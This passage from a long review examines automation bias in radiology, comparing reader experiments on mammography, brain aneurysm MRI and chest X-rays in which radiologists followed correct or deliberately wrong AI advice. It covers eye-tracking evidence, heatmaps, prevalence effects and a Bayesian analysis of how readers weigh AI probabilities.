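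Beginners gave the system's accuracy a median rating of 9 out of 10 and their own BI-RADS skill a median of 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The system was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, or 76%.

A program that made fewer mistakes would do much less total damage. If readers accepted suggestions as they did in the experiment, beginners would give the correct category in about 62% of cases when the system was wrong 30% of the time, and in about 77% when it was wrong 5% of the time. For the very experienced readers, the figures would be about 71% and 80%. But a high error rate also gives readers more chances to notice that something is wrong. If a program makes a mistake once in 50 cases, readers may trust it more and be less likely to catch the mistake.

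Dratsch and colleagues worry that radiologists who trust the software could stop thinking critically about its output and "start mindlessly following" it, according to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*. The radiologists read faster as the experiment went on, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but practice alone could have made them faster.

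Dratsch suggests that software could show the probability of each output, that radiologists could learn how the system reasons, and that hospitals could make sure radiologists feel accountable for their own decisions. In an editorial, Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna recommended regular feedback on performance and using AI in the background to sort scans. The Cologne experiment tested none of these remedies. Sánchez, who includes the experiment among the nine main studies in his review, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

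### One category off in Milan

Researchers at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan used a real AI program and smaller errors. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read the same 200 mammograms three times between March and June 2024: first without AI, then with it, and finally with AI and a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the program's output. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the sessions were at least a month apart and half of the mammograms showed cancer.

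The program suggested a category on a scale like BI-RADS. For 30% of the mammograms, the researchers shifted this category by one step without telling the radiologists. This affected 60 mammograms, giving 360 readings by the six radiologists in each session with AI. The radiologist saw the AI's category before deciding in half of these readings and after deciding in the other half.

In 65 of 180 readings (36.1%), radiologists saw the AI's category first and went along with it though it was wrong, which the researchers called automation bias. In 61 of 180 readings (33.9%), radiologists first gave a correct category and then changed it to match a wrong one from the AI, which the researchers called anchoring.

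The second name is confusing, because a radiologist who anchored on her own first reading would have kept it, and the Milan researchers would have counted her as unbiased. They measured something closer to automation bias in radiologists who had already made up their minds. The two rates differ by only four readings, so deciding first gave the radiologists little protection, although Pesapane and colleagues suggest deciding first as part of a safer way of working.

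The 36.1% probably overstates the influence of the AI. Radiologists often disagree by one category, so in some of the 65 readings the radiologist may have chosen the shifted category without the AI's influence. The researchers could estimate how many by counting how often, in the session without AI, each radiologist gave the category that the altered output would later suggest. Subtracting that number from the 65 would leave the readings that the AI influenced.

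The 33.9% doesn't have this problem because the researchers recorded a first opinion, but it may understate how often radiologists abandoned a correct first opinion, since some of the 180 first opinions may have been wrong. Without AI, the radiologists were right on 86.2% of the mammograms that the researchers did not alter. If their first opinions were right equally often here, about 155 of the 180 were correct, and the radiologists abandoned 61 of those 155, or 39%.

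As in Cologne, some of these errors would not have changed the woman's care.

### Heatmaps as a remedy

With heatmaps, the radiologists followed the AI's wrong category in 32 of 180 readings (17.8%) when they saw it first. They abandoned a correct first opinion in 31 of 180 (17.2%). Both rates were about half those without heatmaps. The rate of automation bias fell most among the least experienced radiologists, from 41.7% to 20.0%. It started at 30.0% among the most experienced, who still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases with heatmaps.

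Heatmaps had a smaller effect in the researchers' statistical models than in the raw counts. The adjusted odds ratio for automation bias was 0.56, meaning that the odds of a biased reading with heatmaps were 56% of the odds without them. The raw counts give odds of 65 to 115 without heatmaps and 32 to 148 with them, a ratio of 0.38. An odds ratio of 0.56 would lower the starting rate of 36.1% to about 24%, instead of 17.8%. For anchoring, the adjusted ratio of 0.61 also implies a rate of about 24%.

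The order of the sessions could explain part of the fall. All the radiologists used heatmaps in the last session, after they had read every mammogram twice. They may have remembered some cases or become more consistent. They had also seen 60 altered categories in the previous session, and may have learned that the program was often one step off. No statistical adjustment can separate these effects from the effect of the heatmaps, because nobody read with heatmaps earlier or with plain AI later.

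On the mammograms with unaltered output, the radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% in the last session, compared with 86.2% without AI. This counts against the idea that they just stopped trusting the program, because ignoring it would have lost them the benefit of its correct suggestions. But practice could also have raised their accuracy, so the evidence is not conclusive. Halving the error rate in a few months seems a lot for practice alone to achieve, but nobody measured its effect.

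Researchers could separate the effect of heatmaps from the effect of session order by giving half of the radiologists heatmaps in the second session and the other half in the third. A second reading without AI would also show how much radiologists change their minds on their own. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* included one. Four radiologists sorted the same 200 images of breast lesions into benign and malignant twice without AI, six weeks apart.

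The Milan researchers created the errors by changing the category, but the heatmap shows what influenced the program's original output. If they left the heatmaps as they were, a radiologist might have seen a bright patch over a mass next to a category that was too low for it, and the mismatch would have warned her. When the program itself overlooks a mass, its heatmap will probably not highlight the mass either, and when it mistakes harmless tissue for cancer, the heatmap will highlight that tissue, so she gets no such warning. The remedy may therefore work better against these artificial errors than against the program's own.

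The Cologne experiment offers some evidence for this. Images published by RSNA show that its interface displayed a heatmap, which readers could turn off, yet readers still followed the wrong suggestions. The comparison with Milan is loose because the Cologne system was a simulation and its heatmaps may have matched the wrong categories better than the Milan ones did.

Pesapane and colleagues offer other reasons why heatmaps did not remove the bias entirely. Radiologists may misread the coloured patterns, give too much weight to the AI's confidence when the image is ambiguous, or rely on quick judgements under time pressure.

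### Real false alarms on brain scans

The Munich study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), used mistakes that a program had made in ordinary work. The researchers took 20 MR angiography scans, a type of MRI that shows the arteries, from a radiology practice that uses the program mdbrain to search for brain aneurysms. These are bulges in the wall of an artery that can burst and bleed. On ten scans, the program had marked at least one harmless spot, such as a bend in an artery or a funnel-shaped widening where a small branch leaves it. On the other ten, its marks were all correct.

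The nine readers were three trainees with six to twelve months of neuroradiology (radiology of the brain and nerves), three qualified general radiologists and three qualified neuroradiologists. Before starting, they saw five sample cases in which the program had found a real aneurysm. The researchers included these partly to build trust, much as the Cologne team did with its first ten mammograms. The readers looked at the program's marks before the original images.

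Each reader read all 20 scans in two sessions at least four weeks apart. Half the scans had the program's marks in the first session, and the other half had them in the second. Practice therefore affected readings with and without marks about equally, unlike in Milan. The researchers also compared ratings of the same stretch of artery with and without the mark, so a difference between the ratings probably came from the mark.

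The readers rated each stretch on a scale from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). They also recommended either no follow-up, another MRI, or a catheter angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the arteries that can cause complications. The table gives their answers for the ten false alarms. Each group made 30 readings in each condition.

| Group | Rated "certainly no aneurysm", without AI | With AI | MRI recommended, without AI | With AI |
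|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 19 (63.3%) | 7 (23.3%) | 9 | 21 |
| General radiologists | 18 (60.0%) | 14 (46.7%) | 7 | 9 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 (63.3%) | 19 (63.3%) | 8 | 6 |

Only the trainees changed their ratings and recommendations significantly. Recommendations for catheter angiography hardly changed in any group.

The fall from 63.3% to 23.3% may overstate the error, because it includes readers who moved only from "certainly not" to "likely not", which can be reasonable. Kim and colleagues take a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5% from earlier research. At that accuracy, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, so readers should become somewhat more suspicious when they see one. The 12 extra MRI recommendations are better evidence of harm, because they would have sent patients for scans they did not need.

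The three trainees also found more aneurysms with the program. Each looked for the same 12 aneurysms, and together they made 25 of 36 possible detections without AI and all 36 with it. Their specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66, but this drop could be due to chance. The neuroradiologists found nearly all the aneurysms with or without AI.

With the program, trainees found 11 more aneurysms in this set and recommended 12 more MRIs for harmless spots. The ratio would be worse in a clinic, where aneurysms are much rarer. About 2% of people have one, so among 1,000 patients the program would correctly flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 162. If trainees responded as they did in the study, they would find about six more aneurysms and recommend about 65 more unnecessary MRIs. They might respond less strongly, because they would learn that only about one alarm in ten is real.

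Two readers commented that they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons, even if they doubted that there was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they learn of an AI finding and expect the radiologist to justify disagreeing with it. Readers in an experiment face neither pressure, so the neuroradiologists' steady recommendations may not carry over to their daily work.

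### How much experience protects

| | Cologne | Milan | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | Researchers chose the category | Researchers shifted a real program's category by one step | Real false alarms |
| Share of cases with wrong advice | 12 of 40, after 10 correct ones | 60 of 200 | 10 of 20, after 5 correct examples |
| Same cases read without AI | No | Yes, always first | Yes, in balanced order |
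| Effect on the least experienced | Correct ratings 79.7% with right advice, 19.8% with wrong | Followed wrong advice in 41.7% of readings | "Certainly no aneurysm" fell from 63.3% to 23.3% |
| Effect on the most experienced | Correct ratings 82.3% with right advice, 45.5% with wrong | Followed wrong advice in 30.0% of readings | No change |

The Cologne figures are the largest, but their design is the most likely to exaggerate the effect of wrong advice because the figures include the benefit of right advice. The Munich figures isolate the effect best, but there were only three readers in each group. The Milan figures measure something between the two, with breast specialists as readers and errors small enough to be plausible.

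The least experienced readers followed wrong advice most in all three studies, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the most experienced groups had only five, two and three readers. In Milan, the most experienced radiologists followed the wrong category in 18 of 60 readings and the least experienced in 25 of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Cologne results also suggest that experience with a particular type of scan protects radiologists from wrong advice more than general experience does. The moderately experienced readers had worked in radiology for almost twice as long as the beginners, but had read mammograms for only 13 months on average. Wrong suggestions affected them almost as much as they affected the beginners, with a gap of 57 points compared with 60. The five specialists, who had read mammograms for much longer, had a gap of 37. An experienced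 radiologist may therefore be nearly as vulnerable as a trainee when she reads a type of scan she seldom sees, which for many radiologists would include breast MRI.

### Advice that is too high or too low

Experience may not protect radiologists equally well against false alarms and false reassurance. In Cologne, more experienced radiologists were clearly less biased when the suggested category was too high. Beginners scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. The overall rates from Milan do not separate categories that were too high from those that were too low. In Munich, the researchers tested only false alarms.

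Radiologists can probably resist a false alarm more easily than false reassurance. When a program wrongly marks a bend in an artery, a specialist can examine the spot and recognise it as harmless. When the program marks nothing, the radiologist must search the whole scan as if the program were not there. The Karolinska radiologists all had years of experience in breast imaging, yet they gave up many correct findings after seeing the AI's output, which suggests that experience helps less against false reassurance.

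The Munich readers may have been exposed to the same risk. All three groups read faster with the program, including the neuroradiologists, whose average time fell from 153.5 to 117.9 seconds per scan. Some of that saving may come from searching less, which eye-tracking can measure. Many readers assumed the manufacturer had set the program to catch nearly every aneurysm and showed little concern about what it might miss. Kim and colleagues note that earlier studies found sensitivities from 67% to 100% for such programs, so some may miss as many as one aneurysm in three.

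## Eye-tracking studies of mammogram reading with AI

Researchers can track radiologists' eyes to check whether they search less when using AI, as the faster reading in Munich suggested. Groups in Nijmegen and Nottingham did this while radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. The Nijmegen group's program was almost always right, but the Nottingham group deliberately included many cases in which its program was wrong.

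### What an eye tracker records

The Nijmegen tracker was a small device in front of the screen. It shone two infrared lights on the reader's eyes, and a camera recorded the reflections so that software could calculate where on the screen she was looking, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). The tracker took 60 measurements a second.

When people search an image, their eyes jump from place to place and take in detail during the pauses between jumps, called fixations. From the fixations, researchers can calculate how soon the reader first looked at a lesion, how long she looked at it in total (the dwell time), and how much of the breast she covered. To measure coverage, the Nijmegen team drew a circle with a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle around each fixation and calculated the share of the breast inside the circles. For a reader sitting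 60 cm from the screen, each circle would be about 5 cm across.

The team also used fixations to sort the missed cancers into three types. In a search error, the reader never looked at the lesion or the area just around it. In a recognition error, she looked there for a second or less. In a decision error, she looked for longer but still did not recall the woman. Search and recognition errors roughly match the overlook errors in the MRI audits, and decision errors match the interpretation errors.

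Eye tracking gives more direct evidence than the old reports the auditors used, but the one-second limit is only a convention. A reader can dismiss a spot in half a second, or look at a lesion for two seconds without noticing it.

### Nijmegen: a program that was almost always right

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues asked 12 Dutch screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years' experience to read mammograms from 150 women, 75 of whom had breast cancer. They read the mammograms first without AI, then with AI at least 52 days later.

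The program, Transpara, gave each suspicious area a score from 1 to 100 and used the highest score to put the examination in a low, intermediate, medium-high or very high risk category. Radiologists saw the category as soon as they opened a case, and could click a button to see the suspicious areas marked.

| Average over the 12 radiologists | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
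| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time per examination | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

Only the changes in AUC, coverage and time spent on the lesion were statistically significant. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, Gommers's doctoral thesis (2026), gives 95% confidence intervals of −0.3 to +11.4 points for the change in sensitivity and −3.9 to +8.1 points for the change in specificity. Values of d′ and c calculated from the averages show that d′ rose from 2.13 to 2.48, while c changed little, from 0.16 to 0.11. The radiologists therefore seem to have become better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without, with little change in their threshold.

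The average reading time combined two opposite changes. With AI, radiologists spent less time on examinations that the program rated low-risk (20.1 seconds instead of 25.1) and more on those it rated medium-high (47.2 seconds instead of 36.7). Most women in ordinary screening would be rated low-risk, so AI might save time there.

The thesis also gives the share of each type of error among the missed cancers, from which these approximate counts follow:

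| Type of miss | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Search error (never looked at the lesion) | 21 | 10 |
| Recognition error (looked for a second or less) | 50 | 24 |
| Decision error (looked for longer) | 94 | 81 |
| All missed cancers, in 900 readings | 165 | 115 |

Search and recognition errors together fell by about half, from 71 to 34, while decision errors fell by only about a seventh. One would expect this if marks mainly help readers notice lesions. But the differences in the shares could be due to chance, and radiologists still dismissed many cancers after looking at them for more than a second.

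Gommers and colleagues call the new pattern a more efficient search, and point out that experienced radiologists cover less of the image than beginners while making fewer mistakes. Practice may also have contributed, because every radiologist had already read the same mammograms without AI. The thesis cites experiments that balanced the order of the sessions and still found better accuracy with AI, which makes the gain in accuracy more credible. But the radiologists might have searched less the second time even without AI.

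The researchers warn that a narrower search could cause radiologists to miss cancers that the AI misses. Their set of mammograms could hardly test this, because the program put none of the 75 cancers in the low category. It rated four as intermediate, and correct recalls for those four fell from 22 of 48 readings without AI to 19 with it. For one woman with a poorly defined mass, eight of the 12 radiologists recommended recall without AI and four did with it. These numbers are too small to establish a harmful effect.

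### Wolfe's objection about prevalence

Half of the women in the Nijmegen set had cancer, a problem that Jeremy Wolfe raised in an editorial. Wolfe carried out the search experiments on the prevalence effect, which is that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes his estimate that about 0.4% of women in North American screening have the disease. Even if AI took half of the examinations off the radiologist's list, cancer would be present in only 0.8% of the rest. Wolfe asks whether the Nijmegen readers behaved as if cancer were much more common than that.

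Prevalence also affects how much attention the marks deserve. The program put 71 of the 75 women with cancer and four of the 75 without it in its two highest categories, so 95% of the women in those categories had cancer. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 0.4%, only about 7% would have cancer. The Nijmegen radiologists therefore had good reason to look longer at what the program marked, but in a clinic they might learn to glance at a mark and move on. According to Gommers, false marks lowered radiologists' trust in older detection programs.

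Wolfe also pointed out that the program did better alone, with an AUC of 0.99, than the radiologists did with its help. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes him saying that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI in this situation". They relied on it somewhat too little on this set, but readers cannot know in advance that a program will make so few mistakes.

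### Nottingham: cancers the program missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a program from Lunit, the company whose software the Karolinska researchers used. The program marked any place it scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed and 14 healthy women whom it wrongly flagged. The program was right in the other 32 cases, 26 with cancer and six without.

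For the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader found ten of them alone and five or six with AI. Taib and colleagues give p-values for the difference instead of confidence intervals, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the exact value as 0.002. If the test compared each reader's two scores, 0.002 is the lowest value that its exact version can give with ten readers, and it means that all ten did worse with AI.

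The size of the fall is much less certain because it is based on only 14 cancers. A reader who finds ten of them has a sensitivity of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 88%. For a reader who finds six, the interval is about 21% to 67%. Averaging ten readers reduces the uncertainty due to differences between readers, but they all read the same 14 mammograms, so another set of cancers might give a considerably smaller or larger fall.

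The readers' median specificity for healthy women whom the program had wrongly flagged rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. One reason may be the low cut-off for showing marks. AuntMinnie describes a normal mammogram on which the program showed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The program's result would have counted as a correct negative at the Karolinska cut-off of 40. A score of 35 may reasonably reassure a reader about a spot that had worried her.

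The two results could also reflect a stricter threshold. For a single reader with the median scores on the 28 cases that the program got wrong, c would have risen from −0.68 to 0, a large move towards calling fewer women positive, and d′ would have fallen by about 0.3. The Karolinska radiologists shifted in the same direction when they used AI. If the Nottingham readers had become stricter about everything, they would also have found fewer of the 26 cancers that the program had flagged. If the missing marks caused the fall, their sensitivity for those 26 should have held steady or improved.

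### How the Nottingham readers looked at the images

For the cancers that the program missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). For the healthy women it wrongly flagged, readers' fixations lasted 0.54 seconds on average with AI and 0.56 seconds without it. The researchers' abstract and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, report the shorter fixations for these false alarms, but AuntMinnie reports them for the missed cancers. Hall quotes the researchers as describing a quicker, more superficial look at the false marks, and reports that correct output did not change the readers' fixations.

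The researchers conclude that readers missed lesions because they searched less when the program failed to highlight the right area. However, readers made only about one fewer fixation over a 30-second reading, while the typical reader missed four or five more of the 14 cancers. The fixation rate also does not show whether readers looked at the cancer. They may have looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them because the program had not marked them. Sorting the misses by the Nijmegen method would help to answer this. If most were decision errors, making radiologists search the whole breast would not recover those cancers.

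Readers also took longer over cases with more marks, with a median of 34 seconds for four or more marks and 25 seconds for none. Some of the extra time may be due to the images themselves, since a breast with many marks is probably harder to read. The researchers want developers to reduce the number of missed cancers without adding marks, but lowering the cut-off, which was already only 10 in this study, would normally add them.

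As in the Karolinska study, the choice of cases makes the readers' trust in the AI look less sensible than it would be in a clinic. Of the 20 women with a negative AI result, 14 had cancer, whereas in ordinary screening almost none would. The readers also had limited experience with AI, so regular users might respond differently.

### Narrower search when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Together, the studies suggest that AI can narrow a radiologist's search whether or not it has found the cancer. Readers spend more time on the right place when the program marks the lesion, but are less likely to find a lesion it does not mark. Gommers also cites earlier experiments in which people using older detection programs searched less of the image.

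Correct AI output changed where the Nijmegen radiologists looked but had no effect on fixations in Nottingham. These results may not conflict, because the Nottingham study measured how often the eyes paused and for how long, and both can stay the same while the eyes move to different places. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to measure coverage and time on the lesion in the same readers, for cancers the program marks and cancers it misses.

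A second Nijmegen experiment, also in Gommers's thesis, provides stronger evidence that AI's effect on accuracy depends on whether the program is right. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, with and without a version of the same program. The set included an unusually large number of cancers with low AI scores and healthy women with high ones. On mammograms the program got right, the readers' AUC rose from 0.90 without AI to 0.97 with it. On those it got wrong, their AUC fell from 0.38 to 0.23 or 0.21, depending on how the program presented its marks.

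An AUC below 0.5 means the readers usually found the healthy women's mammograms more suspicious than those of the women with cancer, even without AI. This follows from how the researchers chose the cases, because images that mislead a program often mislead radiologists too. The Nottingham readers had the same difficulty without AI, calling 79% of the program's false alarms positive but only 71% of its missed cancers.

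### How much AI must add to make up for its misses

Readers using an AI program can overlook more of the cancers it misses and still find more cancers overall. The net effect depends on how many cancers the program misses, how much readers' sensitivity falls for those, and how much it rises for the rest.

Suppose that the program misses 15% of cancers and that readers' sensitivity for these falls by 32 points, as in Nottingham. Among 1,000 women with cancer, the program would miss 150, and the readers would find 48 fewer of them than they would have found alone. To make up for this, they would have to find 48 more of the other 850, a gain of about 5.6 points:

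gain needed = 32 × 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 5.6 points

The Nijmegen radiologists' sensitivity was 5.6 percentage points higher with AI, on a set in which the program gave every cancer at least an intermediate score. If readers gained that much on the 85% of cancers that a program finds, and lost as much as the Nottingham readers did on the other 15%, they would detect as many cancers with AI as without it. If the gain were instead at the lower or upper end of the Nijmegen confidence interval, overall sensitivity could fall or rise by about five points.

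The break-even gain depends strongly on the program's miss rate:

| Share of cancers the program misses | Gain needed if sensitivity for missed cancers falls by 16 points | Gain needed if it falls by 32 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 15% | 2.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 30% | 6.9 points | 13.7 points |

The row for 30% is plausible, because the Karolinska program alone missed 31% of the cancers in its set at a cut-off of 40. Some of those cancers were diagnosed up to two years after the mammogram, so they may have been hard or impossible to see on it.

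The 32-point fall in sensitivity in Nottingham may be larger than would occur in ordinary screening. AI can only make readers miss cancers that they would otherwise have found, and the typical Nottingham reader, working without AI, found 71% of the cancers the program missed. In Nijmegen, radiologists working alone recalled the women with the four intermediate-rated cancers in only 46% of readings. If AI made them miss about 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have found, as in Nottingham, their sensitivity would fall by 21 points. If the program missed 15% of cancers, sensitivity for the cancers it marked would then have to rise by about 3.7 points to offset the loss.

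Readers who have used a reliable program for years may check its results less and so make more errors when it is wrong. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good program might not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine changes the program's performance. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its program on a separate set of mammograms that represents its own patients. These tests would estimate the program's miss rate, but to find out how much those misses affect its radiologists, the hospital would also have to test them with and without the program.

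## Chest X-ray experiments that separated AI advice from clinical history

The Karolinska study could not show how readers combine AI advice with clinical history. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays by giving or withholding each kind of information separately.

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and used the X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford. Radiologists always saw the X-ray, with the AI's predictions, the clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI program, CheXpert, uses only the image. It gives a probability for each of 14 findings and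 does not mark where they are on the image.

Before starting, the radiologists read about the program's accuracy and saw 50 example X-rays with its output. For each finding, they used a slider to estimate the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (a problem with the heart or the space around it).

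Agarwal and colleagues divided the radiologists into three groups:

| Group | Radiologists | Patients per radiologist | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 159 | 60 | Different patients in each of the four conditions |
| B | 33 | 60 | The same patients in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| C | 35 | 50 | The same patients without AI, then with it |

Radiologists in group A could not be influenced by memory of a case, but their results do not show what a radiologist would have said about the same patient without AI. Groups B and C provide that comparison, but their radiologists might remember a case or improve on a second look. Memory seems to have had little effect in group B, because radiologists moved towards the AI's figure when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.

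### What the AI and the history changed

No test can settle whether most of these findings are present, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital. Each specialist estimated the probability of each finding, which counted as present (100%) if their average was above 50% and absent (0%) otherwise. When the radiologists saw only the X-ray, their probabilities differed from the panel's answer by 22.6 percentage points on average.

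The clinical history reduced this distance by 0.9 points, or 4%. The AI's predictions increased it by 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The AI's effect was about the same with and without the history.

The radiologists' probabilities were about 18% closer to the program's when they could see its figures. The program's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of its figures with theirs reached 0.88. AI also made the radiologists about 4% slower.

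The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the program's probability for a finding brought radiologists' judgements closer to the panel's when that probability was below 20%, but moved them further away when it was middling. Extra information should not harm the judgement of a reader who weighs it correctly, so the radiologists must have made some mistake with the middling figures.

Both main results depend somewhat on the panel. Its members had seen the clinical history, so radiologists who also had it might agree with them more often, even where the history misled both groups. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with other participants who had seen only the X-ray, the benefit of the history disappeared. When they used participants' readings as the standard, the program's rank also fell from the 78th percentile to between the 43rd and 48th. The panel is probably the better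 standard, because participants may share habits that the specialists do not. But the lower rank makes the program's lead over the radiologists less certain.

### How to combine two opinions

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a reader who follows Bayes' rule. The calculation is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability divided by 1 minus the probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, lower probabilities are negative and higher ones positive. Multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio then becomes adding a number, and the model is:

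log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

For a Bayesian reader, b and d are both 1, and the "evidence from the AI" is only what the program adds to what she has already seen. The model allows two departures from this:

- **Too little weight on the AI.** If b is smaller than d, the reader gives the program's evidence less weight than her own. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, and it is a form of under-reliance.
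- **Treating the AI as independent.** The reader takes the program's figure as if it came from a separate source, although both have looked at the same X-ray. They call this signal dependence neglect.

Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of patients have an airspace opacity, which is log-odds of −1.73. The program gives one patient a 30% probability of an opacity, and 30% of patients who get that figure have one. The log-odds for 30% are −0.85, so the program's figure alone is evidence of +0.89 in favour of an opacity.

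However, the radiologist has already noticed a cloudy patch and put the probability at 40% (log-odds −0.41). For patches that look like this to her, the program usually gives more than 30%, so its figure is mildly reassuring. Suppose that 30% of the patients for whom she says 40% and the program gives 30% have an opacity. Then the program's figure adds −0.44 to the log-odds.

| Reader | Log-odds with AI | Probability |
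|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | −0.41 − 0.44 = −0.85 | 30% |
| Gives the AI too little weight | (0.88 × −0.41) + (0.26 × −0.44) = −0.47 | 38% |
| Treats the AI as independent | −0.41 + 0.89 = 0.48 | 62% |
| Makes both errors | (0.88 × −0.41) + (0.26 × 0.89) = −0.13 | 47% |

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights of 0.88 and 0.26. A reader whose only error is giving the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, from 40% to 38%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this error alone can never make AI advice harmful, as long as she weighs her own opinion correctly. Treating the program as independent can push her the wrong way, as it does here. Giving it little weight then limits the damage, so training radiologists to trust the program more, without also teaching them that its evidence overlaps with their own, could make their readings of such cases worse.

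The errors also affect whether the patient gets follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues estimate from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical radiologist considers a false alarm half as bad as a miss, so she should recommend follow-up when the probability is above one in three. In this example, the Bayesian reader would drop the follow-up, while the reader who makes both errors would become more confident in recommending it.

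### How they estimated the two errors

Estimating b and d requires readings of the same patient with and without AI, so Agarwal and colleagues used groups B and C, with 11,420 observations. They measured each part of the equation separately:

1. The log-odds with AI come from the probability the radiologist gave when she saw the program's figure.
2. The log-odds without AI come from her other reading of the same X-ray. She might have set the slider a little differently on another day, so they used other radiologists' readings of that X-ray to correct for this noise.
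3. They calculated the AI's evidence in two ways. One compares the program's figure with how common the finding is, which gives the +0.89 in the example. The other uses a machine-learning model to predict the panel's answer from the program's figures and the radiologist's own, and subtracts her own log-odds, which gives the −0.44.

The version of the evidence that ignores the overlap explained what the radiologists reported far better than the versions that allow for it, with a misfit score of 3.3 compared with about 30. In that version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists used about a quarter of the program's evidence and most of their own.

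The results for different kinds of case fit this account. In 22.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap would push radiologists the wrong way, and AI moved them 4.2 points further from the panel. In 25.1%, it would push them the right way without going too far, and AI moved them 9.5 points closer. In the other 52.4%, it could push them the right way but too far, and AI moved them 3.2 points further away. Weighted by how common each kind of case is, the gains and losses almost cancel, leaving radiologists 0.2 points further from the panel on average.

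The method assumes that a radiologist's probabilities for all the findings on an X-ray capture everything that she and the program both saw. If they do not, the estimated overlap will be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment in advance, but not this part of the analysis.

The weights don't explain why radiologists used the advice as they did. A radiologist who underestimated the program's accuracy would give it too little weight even if she reasoned perfectly, and 16% of participants said afterwards that they thought it was inaccurate. Habits such as averaging could also produce part of the pattern. A reader who averages her own estimate of 10% with the program's 30% will move up to 20%, even when the program's figure should lower her estimate.

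### Why they would rarely give a case to both

Agarwal and colleagues next asked whether the program, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the program's figure should decide each case. They let the choice depend on that figure, set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, and varied the cost of a missed finding.

For airspace opacity, the program should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, mostly without seeing the program's estimate. The policy with the fewest and least costly errors would also save about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

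This result would change if readers combined the two opinions correctly, as a Bayesian reader would. Even if a miss cost $10,000, the program would decide 21% of cases alone, because a Bayesian reader would reach the same decision anyway. Radiologists with AI would decide the rest, since a Bayesian reader always does at least as well with the program's figure as without it.

The weights explain why actual radiologists add so little. When the program gives 5% and a radiologist would have said 20%, the estimated model predicts that she will report about 18%. This is a slight improvement, but the program's own figure is usually closer to the panel's answer, and using it takes no radiologist time. When the program gives a middling probability, the radiologist does better without seeing it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated their recommendation directly from how well each option performed in the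 experiment, so it does not depend on the log-odds model.

It does depend on several other assumptions:

- **One finding at a time.** An X-ray that the program clears for airspace opacity may still show a broken rib, so a radiologist may have to look at it anyway, and the saving in time would shrink.
- **Unchanged readers.** If the program takes the easy cases, the remaining ones will be harder and more often abnormal. The prevalence effect suggests that radiologists would then change their threshold, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their expectations about the cases might change.
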